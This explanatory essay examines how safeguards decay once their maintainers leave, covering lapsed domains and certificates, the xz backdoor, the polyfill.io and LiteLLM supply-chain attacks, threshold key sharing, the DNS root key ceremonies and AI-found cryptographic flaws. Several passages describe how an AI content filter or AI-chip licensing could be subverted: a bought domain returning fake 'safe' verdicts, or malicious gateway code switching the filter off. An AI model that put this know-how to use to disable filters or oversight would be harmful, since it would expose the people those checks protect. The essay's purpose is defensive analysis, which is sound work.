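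Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* says the customer is ultimately responsible for updating the Secure Boot certificates. That is a lot to expect of people who have never heard of them, although Windows now gives some warning. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate update status in the Windows Security app* describes a yellow badge that may appear when the hardware or firmware blocks the new certificates, and a red one for when the PC can't receive an existing security fix.

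Ordinary Windows updates could be affected next. PCs use another set of certificates to confirm that Microsoft's update servers are genuine. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) says that some of these expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most PCs will get a fix through their monthly updates, but some versions of Windows will need an administrator's help. PCs that miss the fix could stop receiving security updates, as Pogorelec warns in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026). A PC left switched off throughout 2027 might need new certificates to reach the service that supplies them. Even an orderly replacement, such as the planned change of the internet's root key, has to reach every device that relies on the old key.

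### Why the trust persists

In each of these cases, somebody had stored a name or key in a system that could not detect whether the owner of that name or key was still maintaining it. GlobalSign's software had the address of a WHOIS server, and the PCs had a list of certificates. Nobody noticed a fault because both continued to work as configured.

Abandoned names and keys create different risks. Whoever next registers an abandoned name gets the trust that other people's software places in it, much as attackers do when they hijack abandoned software packages. An abandoned key can't be re-registered, so nobody new can sign anything with it unless they steal it or work it out.

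Signatures therefore offer some protection when an address changes hands. Many of the programs that people requested from the abandoned buckets were unsigned. If the developers had signed them and the requesting computers had checked the signatures, watchTowr could have withheld the files but not replaced them with its own. It could still have supplied an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, which is the same danger the forgotten shims posed. Safety still depends on people who keep renewing trusted names and can revoke bad programs signed with trusted keys.

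### If an AI filter's address lapsed

Suppose a school runs an open-weight chatbot on its own computers and sends every answer through a small company's filter. The company goes bankrupt and its liquidator switches off the servers. If the school's software shows answers even when the filter doesn't respond, pupils will see unfiltered answers, but the software will probably record an error each time, and someone may notice.

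A year later the company's domain registration lapses and a stranger buys the domain. The stranger sets up a server that marks every answer as safe. The errors stop, so the fault appears to be fixed. Encryption doesn't help, because the stranger controls the domain and can get a genuine certificate for it. The stranger also receives a copy of every answer the chatbot gives, including any personal details it repeats from pupils' messages. This is worse than an ordinary outage, in which the school keeps its data private and has a chance of noticing the problem.

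Jigsaw's Perspective filter is unlikely to end this way, because Google can easily afford to keep an old address. The liquidator of a bankrupt start-up would have little reason to keep one.

If AI chips accepted any approval sent from their licensing server's address, whoever bought that address could unlock all of them. If they accepted only licences signed with a particular key, the buyer could withhold licences but not issue valid ones, and chips that fail closed would stop working, as they would if the server had simply shut down. The buyer would still see which machines were requesting licences and roughly where they were, as watchTowr did with its visitors. For advanced AI chips, that information could be valuable to smugglers and foreign intelligence services.

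A filter could use signatures too. The company would sign each verdict together with a copy of the answer it had checked, and the school's software would reject any verdict without a matching signature. A stranger who bought the domain could not then forge a verdict or reuse an old one for a different answer. The school would face an ordinary outage instead, and its software would still have to either let answers through or block them. Someone would also have to protect the signing key, since a liquidator might sell it with the company's other assets.

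### Who did the repairs?

These cases suggest that a safeguard can survive neglect by one institution if enough others around it are functioning well. GlobalSign fixed its fault in days, Amazon took over the abandoned buckets so that nobody could misuse them, and Microsoft seems to have replaced the keys on most supported home PCs.

But the repairs depended on many institutions. The .mobi case needed a security company, a news site, a British government agency, a non-profit group and GlobalSign's compliance staff. Industry rules also required GlobalSign to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of confirming that it rested on an unreliable check. The Secure Boot replacement relied on Microsoft and dozens of PC manufacturers. If AI companies were failing at a time when governments, standards bodies and the press were also weak, there would be far fewer people to repair an abandoned filter.

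The repairs also depended on luck, as Bonjean's report acknowledges. watchTowr hadn't told GlobalSign about the fault, and if Ars Technica hadn't either, criminals could have exploited it between the publication of the research and GlobalSign's response. The old domain had apparently been available for about eight months when watchTowr's server went live, and the oldest of the shims was about 13 years old when Microsoft revoked it. There may be other, unreported cases, since a criminal who bought an abandoned address would have no reason to publish the results.

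Millions of people use certificates and Secure Boot, and researchers can build their reputations by finding flaws in them. A filter used by a few hundred schools would probably attract much less attention. The .mobi repair isn't permanent, either. When watchTowr published its findings, many systems were still sending queries to the old address, and somebody will have to keep renewing that $20 domain until those queries stop.

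## What happens to open-source software when its maintainers leave?

A school that buys an AI filter also gets a lot of code that the filter company didn't write. Programmers save time by using packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs such as opening a compressed file or answering a web request. The packages a program needs to work are called its dependencies. Most packages come from public registries, such as npm for the language JavaScript and PyPI for Python, the usual language for AI. These packages often have dependencies of their own, which the program then relies on indirectly. According to *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019), a fifth of npm packages had more than 100 dependencies, counting indirect ones, and a fifth of PyPI packages had more than 10.

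Most of these packages are open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code. Companies pay to maintain some of them, but many rely on volunteers. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues describe a small number of overburdened developers who may leave at any point, often because they have changed jobs or lost interest, and more often than not nobody takes over from them.

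Developers build AI filters, model servers and safety tests the way they build other software. A filter needs packages to receive the text, prepare it for the classifier, run the classifier and return the verdict. Malicious code in any of those packages can usually do anything the filter can, including approving every answer.

### How often do maintainers leave?

A package that hasn't changed for a year may be abandoned or simply finished. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* counted every package without a new release in 12 months as abandoned, which came to about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages. This is likely an overestimate, according to the paper.

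Miller and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a package as abandoned if its developers said so, for example in a notice at the top of its documentation, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with none. They tested 28,100 npm packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. Developers abandoned 4,108 of them, or 15 per cent, during those six years. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses packages whose developers gradually stopped working on them. Popularity didn't seem to prevent abandonment, since the abandoned packages had about as many downloads as the others.

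About 78,000 active projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, directly used one of these packages when its developers left. In a sample of 2,288 such projects, only 18 per cent had removed the package by September 2023, and those took 13.5 months on average. Projects responded more often to known security flaws. In a similar sample, 44 per cent installed a fix, even excluding those that install fixes automatically.

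The other 82 per cent weren't necessarily careless. An abandoned package may work for years, and replacing it takes time and can introduce new faults. *Designing Abandabot*, an interview study with 22 open-source maintainers, found that the impact of abandonment depends partly on how deeply a project relies on the package and whether an alternative exists. Some developers also don't realise that a package has lost its maintainer. Miller and colleagues found that projects removed abandoned packages about 1.6 times as fast when there was an explicit notice of abandonment, so departing maintainers can help by posting one.

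Another remedy is for groups of volunteers to adopt abandoned packages, as *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends. But these groups need volunteers too, and packages are often abandoned because there are too few volunteers.

These figures suggest that some of an AI filter's dependencies will probably lose their maintainers within a few years. If 15 per cent of packages lose their maintainers every six years, and the losses are independent, a filter with ten dependencies has only a one in five chance of keeping them all maintained for that long. A filter with 100 dependencies would have about 15 left unmaintained. The rate for AI software could be quite different, though, since Miller and colleagues studied JavaScript packages.

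### The new maintainer of xz

Finding a successor can be worse than having none. xz is a set of file compression tools widely used on Linux. Lasse Collin, who helped design its file format between 2005 and 2008, was still maintaining the tools as an unpaid hobby in 2022. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker gained his trust.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. The following spring, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens then urged him to hand over part of the project. Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to pressure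 Collin, since many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release, and in February 2024 added a backdoor, a hidden way into any computer that runs the software. Most of it was inside files that looked like test data. These were unlikely to attract much attention, because xz had always had such files and people can't easily read them. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged releases that Linux distributors use, but not in the public code.

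Several versions of Linux load part of xz into the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. On those machines, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a programmer, found the backdoor because his logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and a tool for detecting memory errors was producing odd results. He published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he stressed that he was not a security researcher. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. If the attacker had written faster code, the backdoor might well have reached the ordinary versions that run many of the internet's servers.

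Freund could trace the fault himself because the code was open. But openness hadn't led anyone to check who Jia Tan was, or to give Collin enough help that he didn't need a stranger's. The project would clearly not have counted as abandoned under Miller and colleagues' test, because it became busier after Jia Tan arrived. Although an abandoned package gets no fixes, its users don't receive new malicious code from it.

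### The sale of polyfill.io

Someone who wants control of a package can also buy it. Polyfills are pieces of code that give old web browsers features they lack, and polyfill.io was a free service that supplied them. Willison (2024) recalls in *25th June 2024* that the Financial Times developed the service and later spun it off. Websites that used it had visitors' browsers fetch the code from polyfill.io instead of hosting their own copy, so whoever owned that domain could change what ran on all of those sites.

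In February 2024, the company Funnull bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. The project's creator began warning people that month to stop using the domain, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*. Many didn't hear the warning or didn't act on it. In June, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was serving malicious code that redirected some phone users to a betting site.

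Website owners had little chance of noticing the code, because it ran only on certain phones at certain hours, and not at all if it detected a site's administrator. When people complained on the project's GitHub page, someone quickly deleted the complaints.

It would also have been hard to find out who the buyer was. The US Treasury later sanctioned Funnull for supplying online scammers. *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* says that the company bought a code repository in 2024 and altered it to redirect visitors. This fits polyfill.io, though the statement doesn't name it. In March 2026, SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea* reported a security company's claim that a North Korean hacker had passwords for the domain's controls.

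Within days of Sansec's report, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, replaced the malicious code with its own safe version, and the registrar suspended the domain. But Censys' *July 2* (2024) counted 384,773 hosts that still linked to the domain after the suspension.

Two years later, in June 2026, some websites were still loading code from polyfill.io. Visitors to the websites of Toshiba and the retailer Muji saw suspicious login boxes that came from it, according to SC Media's *Toshiba and Muji warn of fake login screens from polyfill.io*. janert.me's *The polyfill.io Sign-In Phishing Incident* traces the same problem on a small personal site to the method recommended for displaying mathematical symbols when the owner set up the site in 2022. Modern browsers no longer needed polyfills by 2024, so most of these sites were taking a serious risk for almost no benefit.

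### An attack on AI software

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that other software uses to send requests to AI models. Prompts and answers pass through it, so it is a convenient place for a filter. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these versions searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled the developer's own. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned other security specialists that the package also installed a backdoor. Some people at risk had never chosen to use LiteLLM, because other AI packages can install it as a dependency. The attacker seems to have wanted passwords, but malicious code in a gateway like LiteLLM could also have switched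 off a filter.

LiteLLM had active maintainers when attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI, the Python package index. Its developer believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its code. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes. The developer replaced its maintainers' passwords, brought in outside investigators and published a clean version six days after the attack. If the developer had already shut down, PyPI could still have removed the malicious versions, but users would have had to work out for themselves which older versions were safe.

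Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies, meaning it used fixed versions instead of fetching the latest ones. Pinning would also be a sensible precaution for a school whose filter company is about to close, since it would keep the filter from installing a hijacked update, though it would also block genuine fixes.

### Why unchanged code becomes less safe

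The code in a pinned package stays the same, but attackers learn more about it. Any complicated program probably has flaws that nobody has noticed. Once someone finds one, they can use it against every copy that still has it. Even a fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions shows them where the flaw was. If an abandoned program contains the same code, they can attack that program, and nobody will repair it.

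The software around the package changes too. If a new version of Python drops a function that an old filter needs, the school has to keep the old version, which will eventually stop getting security fixes. A tool that was safe when it read only the school's own files may also become unsafe when people start using it to read messages from strangers.

AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in August 2025, AI systems found 18 real flaws in widely used open-source software, as well as dozens that the organisers had planted. The average cost was about $150 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Experts had examined that code for decades, so an obscure package that few people have checked is unlikely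 to be more secure.

Suppose an unmaintained filter has 20 serious undiscovered flaws, each with a 1 per cent chance of being found in a given year. On average, the first discovery comes after about five years. If AI makes each discovery ten times as likely, the first comes after about six months. I made up these figures, but generally, if people find flaws ten times as fast, the software stays safe for about a tenth as long.

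Faster discovery of flaws may eventually benefit maintained software, because its developers can run the same searches, fix what they find and gradually eliminate old flaws. OpenBSD, for example, had maintainers to fix what was found. Finding a flaw in an abandoned package helps only attackers unless someone, perhaps an AI system, repairs it and gets the fix to users. Obscure packages used to have some protection because few skilled people would spend weeks studying them, but that protection disappears if a search costs only a few hundred dollars.

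### Programs that may not need maintainers

Software that rarely changes may be finished rather than abandoned. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* points out that many npm packages are only a few lines long, and that their maintainers may consider the code perfect. When Miller and colleagues tried classifying packages with as few as three changes a year as abandoned, they included too many that were complete and still maintained.

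A short program that checks whether two hashes match might run for decades without a change, because it has little code that could contain a flaw and may need no other packages. That makes it a good model for any part of an AI safeguard that has to keep working without maintainers, and a much better one than a classifier with 100 dependencies.

For larger programs, developers can use formal verification. They write a specification, which is a precise mathematical description of what the program should do, and prove that the code always meets it. A computer checks the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. If the proof rules out a certain kind of flaw, an AI won't find one, however good it becomes at searching.

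The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009. The proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the project took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools. That is far too much work for most volunteer projects, although proofs should take less work as AI gets better at writing them.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, worked correctly. If a processor has a flaw that leaks secrets, a program can meet its specification and still leak them. The specification may also leave something out. If someone changes the program to run on a new kind of processor, the old proof may no longer apply, so even verified software can need upkeep.

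Formal verification could still make part of an AI filter last longer. Developers could prove, for example, that the school's software never shows an answer without a valid signed approval. They couldn't prove that the classifier approves only harmless answers, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything a pupil might ask. If pupils start using a new slur that the classifier doesn't recognise, the verified program will still show any answer the classifier wrongly approves.

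## Who holds the keys, and what happens when they are lost?

If a school's software shows only answers with a valid signature, whoever has the signing key decides which answers the pupils see. Most digital safeguards depend on such a key, because they have to accept changes from their maker and reject changes from everyone else. Usually the maker has a secret key that makes signatures, and every device has a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. A device can verify which key signed an update, but not who used the key.

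The root key needs the most protection because devices use it to verify all the other keys, and no higher key can authenticate a replacement.

### Loss, theft and death

If the only copy of a secret key disappears, old signatures remain valid but nobody can sign new updates or chip licences. The maker can generate another key in seconds, but devices normally accept a new key only if the old one has signed it. Without that signature, somebody may have to update every device by hand.

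Theft is harder to notice than loss, because the owner still has the key. The thief can sign a version of a filter that approves everything, and customers' software will install it. Once the owner finds out, they have to revoke the stolen key and get a new one onto every device, while the thief can still sign instructions that look as genuine as the owner's.

When a key holder dies, the key is lost if nobody else knew the password. If there is a copy on an old laptop, a relative may wipe the laptop, or a stranger may buy it second-hand.

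Keeping more copies of a key makes it less likely to be lost but easier to steal. A threshold scheme eases this tradeoff by splitting the key into shares, so that a set number of holders must act together to use it.

### How to split a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, and it needs little more than school geometry. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A straight line crosses the vertical axis at 5 and rises by 2 with each step to the right, so its height is 7 after one step, 9 after two and 11 after three. Each person receives one of those points.

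Two points determine a line, so any two people who each hold a point can redraw it and see that it crosses the axis at 5, which is the secret. One person learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A parabola takes three points to determine, so using one instead of a line means three people are needed. A curve has plenty of points, so many more people can hold shares than are needed to recover the secret. Real systems use enormous whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, which ensures that too few shares give no hint of the secret.

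In Shamir's basic method, the holders put the key together to use it, and someone could steal it at that moment. In newer schemes, each holder does part of the calculation with their own share, so the complete key never exists in one place.

### The lost election key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is a scholarly society for people who study codes and encryption. It ran its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts.

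The society explained that this rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes (Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). According to heise online's *WTF*, the society seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

Then one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key, which the society called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could read the result, so the society annulled the election and started again. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that Yung resigned as a trustee. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) says that any two of the three trustees would be able to decrypt the new result.

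This was an easy case in most respects. The trustees were experts, the key had to last only for the election, and the society could ask its members to vote again. If the root key for a million chips were lost, their owner would have no such remedy.

### How long would the shares last?

Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share in any year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces lost shares. The chance that a particular share still exists after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.599. If the key needs all three shares, the chance that it is still usable is 0.599^3, or about 21 per cent. If any two of the three are enough, the chance is 65 per cent, and if any three of seven are enough, it is 90 per cent.

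The table extends this to thirty years, with and without replacement. The last column covers the opposite danger. It assumes an attacker approaches every holder once, and each holder has a 10 per cent chance of handing over their share, for money or under threat.

| Shares needed | Usable after 10 years, no replacement | Usable after 30 years, no replacement | Usable after 30 years, lost shares replaced yearly | Attacker gets enough shares |
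|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 12% | 80% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 7% | 97% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 7 | 90% | 17% | over 99.9% | 2.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 42% | under 1% | 89% | 0.02% |

Without replacement, even a key that needs only three of its seven shares has just a 17 per cent chance of still being recoverable after thirty years. If lost shares are replaced every year, the key is lost only if at least five of the seven holders lose their shares in the same year, and the chance of that happening in thirty years is about 1 in 5,500. Replacement does not help a key that needs all three of its three shares, because a single loss leaves too few shares to make a new one.

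Long-term durability therefore comes almost entirely from replacing holders, which takes an institution. Somebody has to ask the holders each year whether they still have their shares, choose successors, and bring enough holders together to make new shares. Everyone should also destroy their old shares, since former holders could otherwise combine them years later.

A lower threshold makes a key harder to lose but easier to misuse. As a reader of Schneier on Security pointed out, when the IACR moved from three of three to two of three, it allowed two trustees to collude, which the old rule had prevented. Another reader suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt the result. That rule looks better because no two trustees could decrypt the result on their own, and the IACR could lose two shares without losing the election. In the table, it also beats two of three in every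 column except thirty years without replacement.

All these figures depend on the holders being independent. A fault in a batch of identical smart cards could destroy several shares at once, and a government might order every holder in its territory to surrender theirs. Seven holders who work in the same building are much less useful than seven independent ones.

### The internet's root key

The strongest working example is the root key of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which turns names such as bbc.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who could alter the directory's answers could send people to a false website, so a set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's names, runs IANA, which looks after the root key. ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) explains that the root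 key signs a second key, which signs the top level of the directory.

IANA keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, IANA's staff meet outside volunteers at one of the sites for what they call a ceremony, which usually takes three or four hours. They use the root key to sign the second key for use over the following three months, while cameras film every step and usually stream it live.

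Twenty-one of the volunteers have a formal role. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21, who come from countries including Sri Lanka, Chile and Zimbabwe. None of them is allowed to work for ICANN or for Verisign, the US company that maintains the top level of the directory.

Fourteen of the Trusted Community Representatives are officers, seven for each site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers before anyone can switch on the device that contains the key. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that IANA invites more than three each time in case flights are delayed. Each officer brings a metal key to open a deposit box at the site. The box holds a smart card that helps start the device, and officers don't take these cards home. They can't sign anything alone. They also watch the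 ceremony and tell the wider internet community whether the staff conducted it properly.

The other seven volunteers hold recovery shares, in case the devices fail. They keep their smart cards themselves, and any five of the cards can unlock the backups of the root key. The backups stay at the guarded sites, so five holders who conspired would still have to break in. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each holder must prove every year that they still have their card, and must travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update it.

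### Could the staff act alone?

The officers have limited power over IANA. Their smart cards are kept in deposit boxes on IANA's premises, and IANA publishes the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card. If the officers can't attend in an emergency, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on camera.

The device still requires three cards, but staff willing to break the rules could get them with a drill. The main obstacles are locks, alarms, cameras, auditors and the likelihood that someone would notice. This is probably a reasonable compromise, since no card is lost when an officer dies. It also means the scheme protects the key better against a few dishonest employees than against a government that controls the two sites, both in the United States.

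IANA has considered other locations. In Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, IANA's head, Kim Davies, explains that more sites could make ceremonies easier to hold but would cost more and give attackers more targets.

Under IANA's ordinary rules, no signature made with the root key may last longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. If the ceremonies stopped, the prepared signatures would run out within months. The servers that look up names for users, called resolvers, would then reject the directory's answers if they checked signatures, and many people would lose access to websites and email. The root key is therefore part of an active safeguard that fails closed.

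### The ceremonies of 2020

IANA came closer to this in 2020 than it had in the previous ten years. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a safe wouldn't open because its lock had failed. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off anti-burglary mechanisms. The ceremony took place four days late.

Then the pandemic stopped most international travel. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could attend the next ceremony (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*). IANA proposed using three officers' cards without the officers present, either by asking them to send the keys to their boxes or by drilling the boxes open. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

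Four volunteers transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who stood in for them on 23 April while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff produced signatures for nine months instead of three, which postponed the next ceremony until February 2021. The longer period also increased the possible damage from a theft. Olaf Kolkman, one of the officers, told TechTarget that quarterly signing limits the damage to about 90 days if a thief gets one of the keys that the root key signs.

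The objection had some force, because for a day everyone who held the credentials worked for the organisation that outsiders were supposed to check. But every transfer was voluntary and the public could watch. A secret scheme with the same mathematics would have given outsiders much less reason to accept the exception.

### Replacing the key

The root key also needs replacing, and every resolver that checks signatures has to learn the new one. IANA publishes the new key alongside the old one and signs it with the old key. A resolver with automatic updates adds the new key to its trusted list after seeing it for 30 days.

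IANA planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust, and these reports suggested that many weren't ready, but the data were confusing. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recalls that some reports listed keys that had never been in use, and others contradicted themselves. ICANN postponed the change by a year, which gave it time to contact software developers who had forgotten to include the new key. After the change on 11 October 2018, ICANN heard of only a handful of resolvers with problems (ICANN, 2018). Two internet providers had outages around that time, but it wasn't clear whether the new key caused them.

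IANA wanted to replace the root key every three years. The pandemic delayed the next replacement, and then the company that made the key-holding devices left the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that there was no successor product and no way to move a secret key into another manufacturer's device. IANA generated a new root key that year but never used it, because the key would have been needed after support for its hardware ended. It changed supplier and generated another key in April 2024. Tamper-resistant hardware protects a key from thieves by preventing anyone from extracting it, but this can also tie the key to a manufacturer that may close.

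The second key replacement took place on 11 October 2026. By July, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys had the new key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that staff at a ceremony in August also prepared signatures for going back to the old key if something went wrong.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch to the root zone's new key had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German report by Domain Brief from the first days, found no major outages, but it did find an administrator whose older mail servers had stopped delivering email and the owner of a home router whose software had only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the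 old key on 11 January 2027, and the next key will use a different algorithm.

Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5 per cent of resolvers sending data still trusted the 2010 root key more than seven years after IANA revoked it. This is probably harmless because IANA has deleted its copies of that key, but if a stolen key were revoked, some resolvers would likewise continue to trust it.

A stolen key would also be harder to replace than one retired routinely. IANA's emergency procedure is to destroy the stolen key if possible, generate another and publish it. But resolvers normally accept a new key because the old one signed it, and a thief could use the stolen key to sign a false one, so operators might have to install the right key by hand. IANA now intends to publish each new key about two years before it comes into use, so most resolvers would already trust a spare if the current key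 had to be replaced early.

### Replacing the people

The 5 per cent in the worked example is close to the actual annual turnover among the root key's holders. IANA's list shows 19 departures from the 21 seats since 2010, or about 5.5 per cent of holders a year. Only four of the original volunteers remain, and none of them is from the first seven officers in Virginia.

Three of the original seven recovery holders remain, and using the backups takes five holders. Some of those who left might still have come if IANA had asked, but Dan Kaminsky, a well-known security researcher who had held a recovery share since 2010, died in April 2021 (Murphy, 2021, *DNS genius and ICANN key-holder Dan Kaminsky dies at 42*). Slides by Ondřej Filip, an officer, show that IANA filled his seat in May 2022. For 13 months there were six recovery holders, and the loss of two more shares would have made the backups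 unusable.

IANA can make these replacements because it keeps 12 volunteers in reserve and asks retiring holders to hand over their credentials at a last ceremony. In April 2024, it replaced two recovery holders and issued new cards to the whole group, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

### Who would hold the key to an AI filter?

A company that filters chatbots for a few hundred schools couldn't afford guarded sites and quarterly ceremonies. It could still split its signing key among, say, two universities, a law firm, a teachers' association and a charity, and let any three of them pass the key to a successor if the company closed. The five holders would need a written agreement about when to act, because a liquidator might claim the key as an asset to sell. Somebody would also have to pay for a yearly check that each still had its share.

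The holders of a filter's key would find it harder to know what to sign than participants in a root key ceremony do. Those participants compare hashes before they sign, which confirms that they have the exact keys Verisign sent. The filter's key holders could confirm in the same way that an update came from the right engineers, but not whether the new classifier was any good. Researchers who had used Perspective for years couldn't tell that from its scores. The key holders would have to rely on someone to test each update, and if nobody was writing updates any more, they could keep the key safe for decades and have nothing to sign.

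## Who replaces cryptography and shared standards as they age?

An attacker may be able to work out a secret key even if its holder makes no mistakes. The secret key is mathematically tied to a public key, and a signature method is safe only while nobody can derive the secret key from the public one in a reasonable time. Multiplying 53 by 59 to get 3,127 is easy, but finding those two numbers from 3,127 takes some trial and error. RSA, the oldest signature method in wide use, relies on the difficulty of the same problem with numbers of about 600 digits.

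That protection ends if someone finds a shortcut in the mathematics or builds a fast enough machine. A large quantum computer could do certain calculations fast enough to break both RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. Cryptographers have designed post-quantum methods to resist such a machine.

### How a migration works

Replacing a cryptographic method takes four steps. Cryptographers first choose a successor. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions in which teams submit methods and others try to break them. A standards body then writes an exact specification, so that one company's software can check another's signatures. Next, companies build the new method into their products and get it onto devices people already own. Finally, they make those devices stop accepting the old method.

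Forgeries remain possible until that last step, because if a device accepts both old and new signatures, a forger will use whichever is weaker. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that this makes signatures harder to migrate than encryption, since a system is safe only once it trusts no vulnerable keys. Switching encryption protects new messages at once, but an eavesdropper who recorded the old ones can still decrypt them later.

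The algorithms that replace aging cryptography also age. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts an example in CircleID's *What the NSA’s New Cryptographic Advisory Means for Internet Security*. RSA dates from 1978. In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, worried about quantum computers, it advised anyone who hadn't yet moved to save their money for the next change.

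### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for post-quantum signatures that opened in 2022, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance.

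HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but had not shown whether such a symmetry could be found. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that takes less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

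No product had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world is still choosing its new cryptographic methods.

But somebody has to check what the AI finds. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, but that attack is far too slow to check by running it. The model found the improvement in a week, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If AI produces many more such results, standards bodies may struggle to tell which ones justify a migration.

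### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

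The companies didn't name the affected methods or disclose how, or exactly when, they found the weaknesses, and they have restricted access to the findings. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. Three days earlier, the NSA had published a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice it told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their migration immediately.

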